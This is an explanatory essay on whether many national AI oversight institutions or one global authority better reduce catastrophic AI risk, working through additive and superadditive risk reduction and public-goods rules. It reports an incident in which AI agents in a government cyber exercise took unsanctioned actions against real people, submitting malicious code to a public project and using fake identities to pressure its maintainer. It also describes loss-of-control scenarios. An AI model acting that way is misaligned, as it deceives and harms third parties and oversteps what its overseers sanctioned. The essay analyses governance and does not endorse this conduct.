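# Many national AI institutions or one global authority: how their effects on catastrophic risk combine

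## National institutions, networks and a single authority: the background

Several countries have set up state institutions to test or supervise the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some people want governments to go further and buy stakes in the companies that build them. Almost all of these institutions are national, but people nearly everywhere use AI models built by a few companies, most of them in two countries. Policymakers and researchers disagree about the combined effect of a growing number of national institutions. The institutions may reinforce one another or mostly repeat one another's work, and some believe that only a single global authority could prevent the worst outcomes.

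### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text or computer code, whereas older AI systems usually did one. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data with specialised chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. Because the frontier moves as models improve, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

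Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Most accounts trace this risk to misuse, loss of control, or destabilising competition.

Misuse occurs when a person or a state uses a model as a tool for attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The misuse recorded so far is varied but falls well short of catastrophe. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

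Loss of control can happen without anyone acting maliciously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This includes people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining measures meant to contain them. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these scenarios. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios as only weakly plausible but still recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities involved as models become more autonomous.

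Competition is dangerous mainly because it makes the other two routes more likely. A company or state that stops to test its systems loses ground to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to move sooner than it would alone. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the political scientists Tallberg, Erman and colleagues compare this with the nuclear arms race, where the large rewards for being ahead discouraged caution.

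*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports rough estimates from a late-2025 survey of 272 experts about the following five years. If organisations and governments continued as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, and from competitive dynamics at about 17%. If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the estimates fell to 12% and 7%. These are averages of opinion, and the threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low, since either a financial loss above 100 billion dollars or a million deaths counted. The gap between the two scenarios is more informative than either level. The experts evidently think that ordinary policy can remove about half of the risk from these two sources, and that a good deal would remain.

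In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. Staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see the most that the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities and used them to press the person in charge of the project, who refused to accept the code.

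AISI found no resulting harm. It cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it could not yet tell how far the agent had treated the setting as fictional. But nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and the case was not isolated. Anthropic has reported separate incidents in which a misconfiguration gave its models a live internet connection during tests that were supposed to be offline. Oversight bodies can also create smaller risks while looking for large ones. AISI itself chose to allow the open connection, and it concedes that it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

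### Where the developers are

The July incident involved British officials testing American models, a common arrangement because very few countries have their own frontier developers. The London research institute Chatham House describes the companies behind frontier AI, including suppliers of chips and cloud computing, as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. It cites private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and projected AI investment of $98 billion in China for 2025; together the two countries outspend the rest of the world. Other countries also build general-purpose models. Examples listed by Bengio and colleagues include language models from France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland.

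The host state, the country with legal power over the place where a developer trains and keeps a frontier model, carries unusual weight. It can order a developer on its territory to stop, while other governments have to rely on agreements with the company, control of access to their own markets, or persuasion. The two main host states, the United States and China, have little reason to share their power at present. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Many other governments worry more about securing access to the technology than about restricting it. A simple count of institutions is therefore misleading, because a new institute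 in a country with no frontier developer is not equivalent to one in Washington or Beijing.

### The institutions

A national oversight body is a state institution that tests, supervises or licenses frontier AI. These bodies work in different ways. AISI tests models in partnership with their developers, and by December 2025 it had published research on more than 30 frontier systems. The European Commission's AI Office, strictly a regional body, implements a binding law, the EU's AI Act. They also cover different risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

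These bodies are also small compared with the AI industry. When the UK government announced its institute in 2023, it provided £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. In most countries, the surrounding laws and institutions are also incomplete. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting standards in 16 countries, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. About a fifth had them for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. The assessment draws on public information about laws and institutions, so a high score shows that a country has prepared but is little evidence that anyone is safer.

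A national AI fund is public money that a state uses either to buy shares in AI companies (an ownership fund) or to pay for work on AI safety (a research fund). *Lead, Own, Share*, a paper that Matrice Jacobine posted in 2025, proposes ownership through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, as a way for countries to handle the economic and strategic effects of AI. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?*, a forum post about a similar idea from the US senator Bernie Sanders, suggests that such a fund might lead companies to give AI risks more weight, by analogy with the foundation that holds part of OpenAI. But a public owner would also profit when its companies grow quickly, which could have the opposite effect. A research fund avoids this conflict but gives the state no vote in any company.

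A network consists of national institutions that stay legally separate but share information, methods or rules. The main one for frontier AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. *Safer together* recounts that governments launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members have since tested models jointly.

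A single global authority would be one international body with the power to set rules for frontier AI everywhere and, in strong versions, to enforce them. No such body exists. The idea gained attention in 2023, when three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Some proposals go well beyond regulation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for a single multinational project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. The project would be both developer and authority, with at least a short-term monopoly, and its managers could use their lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

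### From separate rules to a world regulator

These arrangements range from fragmented to centralised. Tallberg and colleagues call governance centralised when one authoritative institution is at the centre of a field, as the World Trade Organization is in trade, and decentralised when parallel institutions partly overlap.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected national rules | Each state, for itself | A domestic AI law drafted without regard to other countries |
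| Network | Each state, after sharing information or methods | The network of national AI institutes |
| Regime complex | Several international bodies with overlapping tasks and no common superior | Climate policy |
| Single global authority | One international body | None for AI; trade comes closest among existing fields |

In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and institutions that states use to manage a shared problem, and a regime complex is several overlapping regimes on one issue. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate policy as an example. Climate policy has a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, separate funds for poorer countries, clubs of large economies and a coalition of cities, and none of these has authority over the rest. Carnegie expected AI governance to develop the same way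 because it thought the problems were too varied, and relations between the major powers too difficult, for any one body. A regime complex lets a few willing countries start work without waiting for a treaty. However, it also leads to gaps, duplicated effort and forum shopping, where a government chooses whichever body suits it best.

Events since then fit the forecast fairly well. The World Internet Conference reports that in July 2026 a new UN scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report, and that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN has also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, but none of these steps has produced a central regulator.

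Real arrangements mix positions on the scale between many national institutions and one global authority. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats the two ends as simplifications and points out that AI governance may sit in several places at once, depending on the unit of analysis. The EU's AI Act, for example, is centralised for the member states but is one of several regional regimes globally. Some proposals deliberately combine national and international layers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would combine domestic regulation and testing by national institutes with an international agency, an AI counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new bodies, whose functions range from building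 scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. It leaves open whether a new body should be tightly centralised or should coordinate many others.

Whether to centralise AI governance is too coarse a question to settle in general. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of other international regimes. They found that efficiency and political power favour a central body, that the risk of it being slow and brittle counts against one, and that several other considerations depend on how states design the institution.

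### The claim that the whole exceeds the parts

The strongest argument for building similar national institutions in many countries is that together they reduce catastrophic risk by more than the sum of the reductions each would achieve alone. Such an effect is usually called "more than additive" or "superadditive", and a proper test for it needs a definition of "alone". This claim is much stronger than saying that more oversight is better than less. Ten institutes might each do some good and still achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, for instance if all ten ran the same test on the same model and missed the same flaw.

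Few writers assert the claim in these words, but some would be drawn to it. *Safer together* argues that each country must deal with its own AI risks and that countries must also coordinate because the technology crosses borders. The World Internet Conference likewise wants countries to turn their separate efforts into joint action. Both argue for coordination, but neither shows that having more institutions would multiply the benefit. Supporters of polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making centres take account of one another under some shared rules, would probably go further. Their tradition goes back to the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

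Sceptics have different reasons to doubt that many national bodies would help. Those who accept Forethought's case for a single project will probably think that such bodies would leave the race between developers intact. Chatham House considers international cooperation on AI nearly impossible under present conditions and suggests that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. If that is right, national bodies will have few chances to strengthen one another before a crisis. A more modest sceptic could accept that governments will cooperate but still expect the redundancy that Carnegie warns of.

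No published study appears to have directly measured how these institutions' effects on catastrophic risk combine. The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes nearest, since it compares risk with and without mitigation. But it described the mitigations only in broad terms, so one expert may have pictured a single strong regulator and another thirty weak ones. The World Internet Conference's readiness scores compare countries' preparations but do not estimate risk. A direct measurement would require comparing the risk with each institution acting alone to the risk with all of them together, and nobody can observe a world in which, for example, only the British institute exists. There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate rates. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of the mechanisms by which one institution's work changes the value of another's, and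 the experience of fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear security, where national authorities have dealt with cross-border dangers for decades.

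## What it means for risk reduction to be more than additive

To test whether a group of measures is superadditive, one compares its joint reduction in risk with the sum of the separate reductions, all counted from the same starting point. Let R(none) be the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period without any of the measures, R(A) the probability with measure A only, and R(all) the probability with all of them. Two measures, A and B, are superadditive if

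R(none) − R(all) > [R(none) − R(A)] + [R(none) − R(B)]

The measures are additive if the two sides are equal and subadditive if the left side is smaller. Each further measure adds a bracket on the right, so a test of ten institutions needs 12 probabilities: one for the world with none of them, ten for the worlds with only one of them, and one for the world with all ten.

Epidemiologists use the same comparison to study causes of disease that act together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Separately, asbestos and smoking added 0.56 and 0.84 percentage points, or 1.4 in total. Together they added 4.39, about three times as much.

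This test matters more for deciding whether governments should coordinate than for deciding whether their institutions are worth having. If the institutions are superadditive, governments have a reason to act together that none of them would see by looking only at its own institution. But a superadditive group can still remove very little of a risk, while a subadditive group can remove almost all of it.

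The answer depends heavily on how the institutions are arranged, as three simple cases show. The cases use illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of real risk.

### Several checks on one model

Suppose one dangerous model must pass n independent checks before release, and each check catches it with probability q. The model gets through only if every check misses it, so the remaining risk is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, one check removes 50% of the risk. Two checks remove 75%, which is less than the 100% sum of their separate reductions, so the combined reduction is subadditive. The 25-point difference is the probability that both checks would catch the model, which is counted twice when the separate reductions are added.

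Independent checks on the same model can never catch more than the sum of what each would catch alone. If two checks each catch a fraction q of dangerous models, together they fall short of that sum by q², which is small when the checks are weak. For example, two checks that each catch 5% of dangerous models catch 9.75% together, close to the sum of 10%.

Safeguards can reduce risk less than additively even when their probabilities of failure multiply. Those probabilities multiply only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques for making AI systems safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, the risk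 stays at 10%. Even in the independent case, the combined reduction is far from superadditive. Each technique alone removes 90 percentage points of risk, so their separate reductions add up to 900 points, but there are only 100 points to remove. After the first technique removes 90, the other nine can only reduce the remaining 10. Dependence between the checks, such as a shared blind spot, makes the shortfall larger.

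Giving institutions different jobs doesn't change this result. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) expresses the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If one institution halves c by preventing accidents and another halves g by responding quickly to those that still happen, each alone removes half the risk, and together they remove three-quarters.

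Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still recommend spending on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because after the cheap improvements to one layer, additional money reduces risk more in another. These diminishing returns are a good argument for variety even without superadditivity. They also leave out interactions between layers, which could change the result in either direction.

Checks on one model can be superadditive only if each institution makes the others better at their work. Suppose two institutes each catch 20% of dangerous models alone, and that sharing methods raises both to 30%. Together they catch 51%, more than the 40% that their separate results add up to. But if each institute already catches half of dangerous models alone, the separate reductions add up to 100%, which cooperation cannot exceed. Weak institutions therefore have the most room to be superadditive,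 and good ones may fail the test only because they already catch so many dangerous models alone.

### Several countries that can each cause a catastrophe

Risk reduction is more than additive if each institution guards against a separate source of danger. Suppose that each of k unregulated countries independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The world avoids catastrophe only if no country causes one, so world risk is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With five countries and p = 0.2, that is 0.672. Making one country safe lowers it to 0.590, a reduction of 0.082. Making all five safe lowers it by 0.672, which is 1.6 times the sum of five reductions of 0.082.

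Risk reduction is more than additive because safety in one country achieves little if another is likely to cause the disaster anyway. Safety in one country therefore becomes more valuable as the others improve. In this example, the first country to become safe lowers the risk by 0.082, and the last lowers it by 0.2.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies decisions with this structure. In one example, humanity faces two catastrophes and has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. The overall chance of survival is the product of the two, or 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases overall survival to 3.6%, which is better than raising the 40% to 80%, which increases it to 3.2%. Doing both increases it to 7.2%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points, while the separate gains of 2 and 1.6 points add up to only 3.6.

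People handle such problems badly. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling them how much full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each risk did not help. Officials might do better than these members of the public. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete packages of measures, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, instead of one measure at a time. This approach would also suit a comparison of institutions.

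The superadditive effect is large only when the risks are high. With five countries and p = 0.01, the joint reduction is 1.02 times the sum. The effect is also smaller with fewer countries. With two, even p = 0.2 gives a ratio of about 1.13.

An expert survey by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough sense of scale. Its panel put the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as before. The survey did not divide this risk among countries. If it all came from five countries with equal and independent risks, the ratio would be 1.10, and with any larger number of such countries it would stay below about 1.13. Even on a rather pessimistic view of the danger, then, this mechanism adds only about a tenth to the sum of the separate reductions.

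The formula also assumes that a second catastrophe adds no harm to the first, so the superadditive result holds only for harms that can happen just once, such as extinction or permanent loss of control. It does not hold for a disaster that kills a million people, because two such disasters kill two million. In the example with p = 0.2, the expected number of disasters is 1.0. Making one country safe reduces that number by 0.2 and making all five safe reduces it by 1.0, so the measures are exactly additive.

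### Development that moves to the last unregulated country

Now suppose that companies respond to regulation by moving risky development to a country that is still unregulated. There are five countries, and the world faces a risk of 0.2 as long as any of them remains unregulated. Regulation in up to four countries achieves nothing, but regulation in all five removes the whole risk. The reductions from each country acting alone add up to zero, while the reduction from all five acting together is 0.2, so the combined effect is superadditive. This is an extreme example of what Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution determines the total.

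The table gives the risk that remains as measures accumulate in each arrangement.

| Measures in place | Checks on one dangerous model (q = 0.5) | Five separate countries (p = 0.2) | Development that relocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.488 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.360 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

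Complete relocation is unlikely, but partial relocation has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that risk is proportional to the amount of risky work, and that when one country regulates alone, a share m of its risky work moves abroad and the rest stops. If every country regulates, all the work stops. The total reduction in risk is then 1/(1 − m) times the sum of the reductions each country would achieve alone. This is twice the sum if half the work would move, and ten times the sum if 90% would.

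A high ratio of this kind is hardly good news, because relocation raises it by shrinking the separate reductions, without increasing the joint one. A government that regulates early takes on the burden of regulation but gets little benefit until the others follow. The gain also comes from covering every country, which a single authority could in principle do as well as five national ones. Proving that national institutions are superadditive would therefore not settle whether many institutions are better than one.

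### The same institutions in different places

Real arrangements combine these patterns. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) gives a formula for several independent sources of risk, each with its own layers of protection. The risk from each source is the product of its layers' failure probabilities, and the world survives only if it escapes every source.

Two equally effective institutions can be superadditive or subadditive depending on where they are placed. If two countries each have an independent 0.4 chance of causing a catastrophe, world risk is 0.64. A check that stops half of the catastrophes in one country lowers world risk by 0.12, so two such checks would lower it by 0.24 if their effects simply added. If each country has one check, the joint reduction is 0.28, which is superadditive. If both checks cover the same country, the second stops only half of the catastrophes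 the first misses, and the joint reduction is 0.18, which is subadditive.

Most existing testing looks more like two checks on the same country, since any new institute in a country without a frontier developer would probably test the same American models as the British institute. Misuse may be different, because if criminals in many countries can build weapons with the same model, each national police force or biosecurity agency guards against a partly separate source of danger.

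### Probabilities and logarithms

The choice of scale can also change the answer. Independent checks are subadditive in probability but exactly additive in logarithms, because taking logarithms turns products into sums. In the case with q = 0.5, each check halves the risk, however many others there are, so two checks give two halvings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend counting halvings to decide which layer of protection to strengthen. This works well for layers of a single risk, where a halving has the same effect in any layer.

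The multiplicative measure works less well for judging how much good was done. Halving a risk of 50% prevents far more expected harm than halving a risk of 1%. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug that multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in two groups of patients. The chance rises from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 10% in the second. A hundred doses therefore cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, even though the ratio is the same. For this reason, they think researchers should nearly always report the additive measure, preferably alongside the multiplicative one.

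Howes points out that if a risk recurs every year and a measure halves it permanently, the expected time until catastrophe doubles. Halving an annual risk of 50% then gains two years, while halving an annual risk of 1% gains a hundred. Judged by expected time, the two checks with q = 0.5 become superadditive. Starting from an annual risk of 10%, the expected wait is 10 years with no check, 20 with one and 40 with both, so both together gain 30 years, while their separate gains add up to 20. Howes is unsure that this is the right model, and it suits frontier AI poorly because it requires the annual risk to stay constant for decades.

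The reduction in probability over a fixed period is the better default, since it is proportional to the reduction in expected harm when the size of the catastrophe is fixed. But anyone who claims that institutions reinforce one another should say which scale they are using. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, so saying only that two institutions interact adds little to saying that both have some effect.

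### The choice of baseline

Under this definition, we measure every reduction from the same starting point, most naturally a world with none of the institutions. Epidemiologists do the same. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, defines the separate effect of one exposure as its effect in the absence of the other.

The result reverses if we start with both checks in place and measure the effect of removing them. With two checks at q = 0.5, the remaining risk is 0.25. Removing either one raises the risk to 0.5, an increase of 0.25. The two separate increases add up to 0.5, but removing both checks raises the risk by 0.75, so the checks now look superadditive. A supporter of the institutions could honestly report one result and a critic the other.

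The same is true of the lung cancer figures. For a smoker exposed to asbestos, removing the smoking lowers the risk by 3.83 percentage points and removing the asbestos lowers it by 3.55. These add up to 7.38 points, more than the entire risk of 4.5%. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* explains in passing that reducing either factor also reduces the risk attributable to the other. The sum therefore counts that shared part twice.

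The epidemiologists' formulas can also mislead here. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, which extends the standard index from two factors to many, warns that the factors must not be protective, but oversight bodies are meant to be. Putting two independent checks into the usual formula for risks gives a positive answer, which an epidemiologist would call superadditive, even though the reduction in risk is subadditive. It is safer to calculate the reductions directly, as in the definition above.

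A government deciding what to do now needs to know what one more institution would add to those that exist, so a comparison with a world without any institutions is not very relevant. The business-as-usual scenario in the survey by Saeri and colleagues is closer to the baseline it needs, since it keeps existing practices and adds no new measures against AI risks. An estimate from that baseline would describe only the effect of new institutions and would not show whether the existing ones already reinforce one another.

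### What a real estimate would need

Researchers would need different data to estimate the effect of each arrangement. For checks on one model, they would need to know how often each institution catches a dangerous model and how often several miss the same one. For separate countries, they would need the risk each country contributes. For relocation, they would need the share of risky work that moves when a country regulates. They would also need to know what happens after a warning, because a test that finds a danger lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

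Few countries can collect such data. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, fewer than 40% have relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. Fewer than 30% have them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

When records are missing, modellers ask experts for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining these estimates with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with inputs drawn from a range of plausible values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to obtain the estimates. Experts first judge individually how a given level of AI capability would change each quantity in the model. They then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers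 combine the revised answers.

Testing for superadditivity is difficult in practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that no objective data connect a model's benchmark score to the extra risk it creates. Because suitable experts were scarce, the researchers used a human panel for only one of their risk models, on ransomware attacks against smaller businesses, and simulated the other panels with language models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that such simulated estimates reflect the models' training and may carry its biases. These methods also mostly estimate how much AI raises the chance of harm, while testing for superadditivity requires estimates of how much an institution lowers it.

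According to the cybersecurity study, damage per attack is likely to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, so ordinary incidents are a poor guide to the total. The study also notes that decision-makers may prefer to measure risk by the probability that harm exceeds some amount, rather than by average harm. The choice of measure can determine whether risk reduction is more than additive. For the five separate countries, it is superadditive when measured by the probability of at least one catastrophe, but only additive when measured by the expected number of catastrophes.

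Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. A third party could plant dangerous behaviour in some of a set of models, and several institutes could then test the whole set without conferring. The results would show each institute's catch rate and how far their failures overlap, at least for the kinds of behaviour the third party thought to plant. Estimates of relocation and the host state's response would still depend on judgement.

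Imprecise estimates would probably still be the main obstacle, because the test depends on a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. The 95% interval around the 21.5% estimate from Saeri and colleagues runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and it covers only uncertainty about experts' average opinion. If five equal countries shared that risk, the superadditive part of the reduction would be about two percentage points.

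## Which tasks depend on the weakest country, the strongest, or the number taking part

How much a new institution adds depends partly on its task. Some tasks in AI governance fail if a single country neglects them. Others need only one country to do them well, and a few achieve little until enough countries take part. The economics of public goods can help tell these tasks apart, and experiments show how people behave in each situation.

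### Four rules for combining contributions

A public good is something people can use whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer showed that other rules are possible. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total. His example is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island ringed by dykes, where each citizen decides how strong a dyke to build on their own land. The sea floods the whole island if the weakest dyke breaks, so a citizen gains nothing by building higher than everyone else. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the total. Hirshleifer expected this rule to apply where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance that anyone's effort might win.

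In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus give air-traffic control and measures against money laundering as examples of weakest-link tasks, and defence against asteroids and a cure for Ebola as examples of best-shot tasks. They also mention a version of the sum rule in which some contributions count for more than others. With acid rain, for instance, the value of a country's emission cuts depends on the wind direction.

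A threshold rule adds a minimum below which contributions achieve little. Suppose three countries put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, and each unit of the resulting total removes the same amount of risk. The table shows the results of the test for a more-than-additive effect.

| Rule | Result of all three together | Sum of what each achieves alone | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 | Additive |
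| Weakest-link | 2 | 0 | More than additive |
| Best-shot | 8 | 15 | Less than additive |
| Threshold of 14 units in total | Threshold reached | No country reaches it | More than additive |

### How people respond to each rule

The rules also affect how tempted countries are to leave the work to others. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that does less than everyone else lowers the total for itself too. Under the best-shot rule, every country except the one making the largest effort could stop without losing anything, so each may hope that another will do the work. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in supply tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. Disasters roughly meet the weakest-link conditions, since survival may depend on everyone doing their part, and Hirshleifer thinks this explains why people are often so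 unselfish in them.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory by having people play contribution games under all three rules. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. When they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal. This suggests that governments will coordinate better if they can see what others have already done.

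When a task has a threshold, countries may also not know how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this problem in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* with 580 university students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and everyone in a group lost €15 if the group missed its threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least the threshold amount, while under the sum rule only the group's total mattered. Before the main round, students could see one another's non-binding pledges. The table gives the average probability that a group succeeded.

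| What the group knew about the threshold | Weakest-link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level (15 each, or 150 in total) | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range (14–16 each, or 140–160 in total) | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range (10–20 each, or 100–200 in total) | 15% | 50% |

Average contributions were very similar whether or not the students knew the threshold. The weakest-link groups failed because of a small minority. When the range was wide, 5% of students gave nothing and nobody else could make up for them. If each member has a 5% chance of giving nothing, about 40% of groups of ten and nearly 80% of groups of thirty will contain at least one such person. A weakest-link task therefore gets harder as more countries become essential to it.

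With a known threshold, non-binding pledges raised the success rate from 30% to 90% under the weakest-link rule and from 30% to 60% under the sum rule. Each condition had only eight to ten groups, and the results for the sum rule conflict with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which success fell from 80% to 7% when the threshold became uncertain. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the students in their experiment may have done better because they mostly kept their pledges.

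AI governance resembles the uncertain case, because nobody knows how strict testing or security must be to prevent a catastrophe. An agreed standard would give countries a definite target, but if it were too low, they could all meet it and still be unsafe.

### When a weakest-link task needs a treaty

Caparrós and Finus model treaties in two stages. Each country decides whether to join, and the members then choose the contributions that are best for them as a group. If all countries have the same costs and benefits, they don't need a treaty under the weakest-link rule, because each would choose the same level without one. This result is rather optimistic, since the students in Vienna all faced the same incentives and still often failed to coordinate.

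The problem is harder when countries value safety differently. Suppose that one country values each unit of safety at 10 and another values it at 4, and that providing q units costs each of them q²/2. On their own, the first would choose 10 units and the second 4, so they end up with 4. Their combined net benefit is highest at 7 units each, but moving from 4 to 7 would leave the first country 13.5 better off and the second 4.5 worse off. The second country will refuse unless the first pays it at least 4.5, which is well below what the first would gain.

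Similarly, in the general case, no stable treaty without payments between members raises the level above what countries would provide anyway, while well-designed payments make an effective treaty possible. Caparrós and Finus also found that, paradoxically, the differences between countries that make a treaty stable tend to be those that leave little to gain from it. For AI, governments that mainly want access to the technology might accept stricter rules in exchange for that access or for money. A major power that sees the rules as a threat to its progress would probably be much more expensive to persuade.

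### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI safety is a good that benefits people everywhere, like a stable climate or the eradication of disease. The paper's many co-authors include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese institutions, and not all of them agree with every point.

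They justify the label by arguing that a safer model protects people far beyond the country that made it safer. Companies bear the cost of safety work but get only part of the benefit, so they do too little of it, and governments can also rely on others' efforts. A great power might still have enough at stake to provide safety whatever other countries do, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could also intensify the race between them.

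Calling AI safety a global public good raises several concerns. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and their governments may feel less responsible, although they have most of the power to provide it. Safety work is also hard to separate from work on capabilities, because some safety measures make models more capable or require very capable models. A government that shares these measures may therefore spread abilities it considers dangerous. Safety requirements could also limit poorer countries' use of AI for development. A low risk of catastrophe may be a public good even when the means of achieving it are not. Computing power and expert staff are scarce, and a government can keep a testing tool secret to preserve a technological lead.

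Blomquist and colleagues therefore recommend more research rather than a particular policy. Their concern about responsibility is a good reason to look at each task separately, because countries that share a benefit may not all be able to contribute equally to it.

### Sorting the tasks of AI governance

No study has measured which rule governs each task, so the sorting below is based on how the tasks work. Few tasks follow one rule exactly. Economists also use less strict versions, such as a "weaker-link" rule, under which effort above the weakest country's level still helps, but less.

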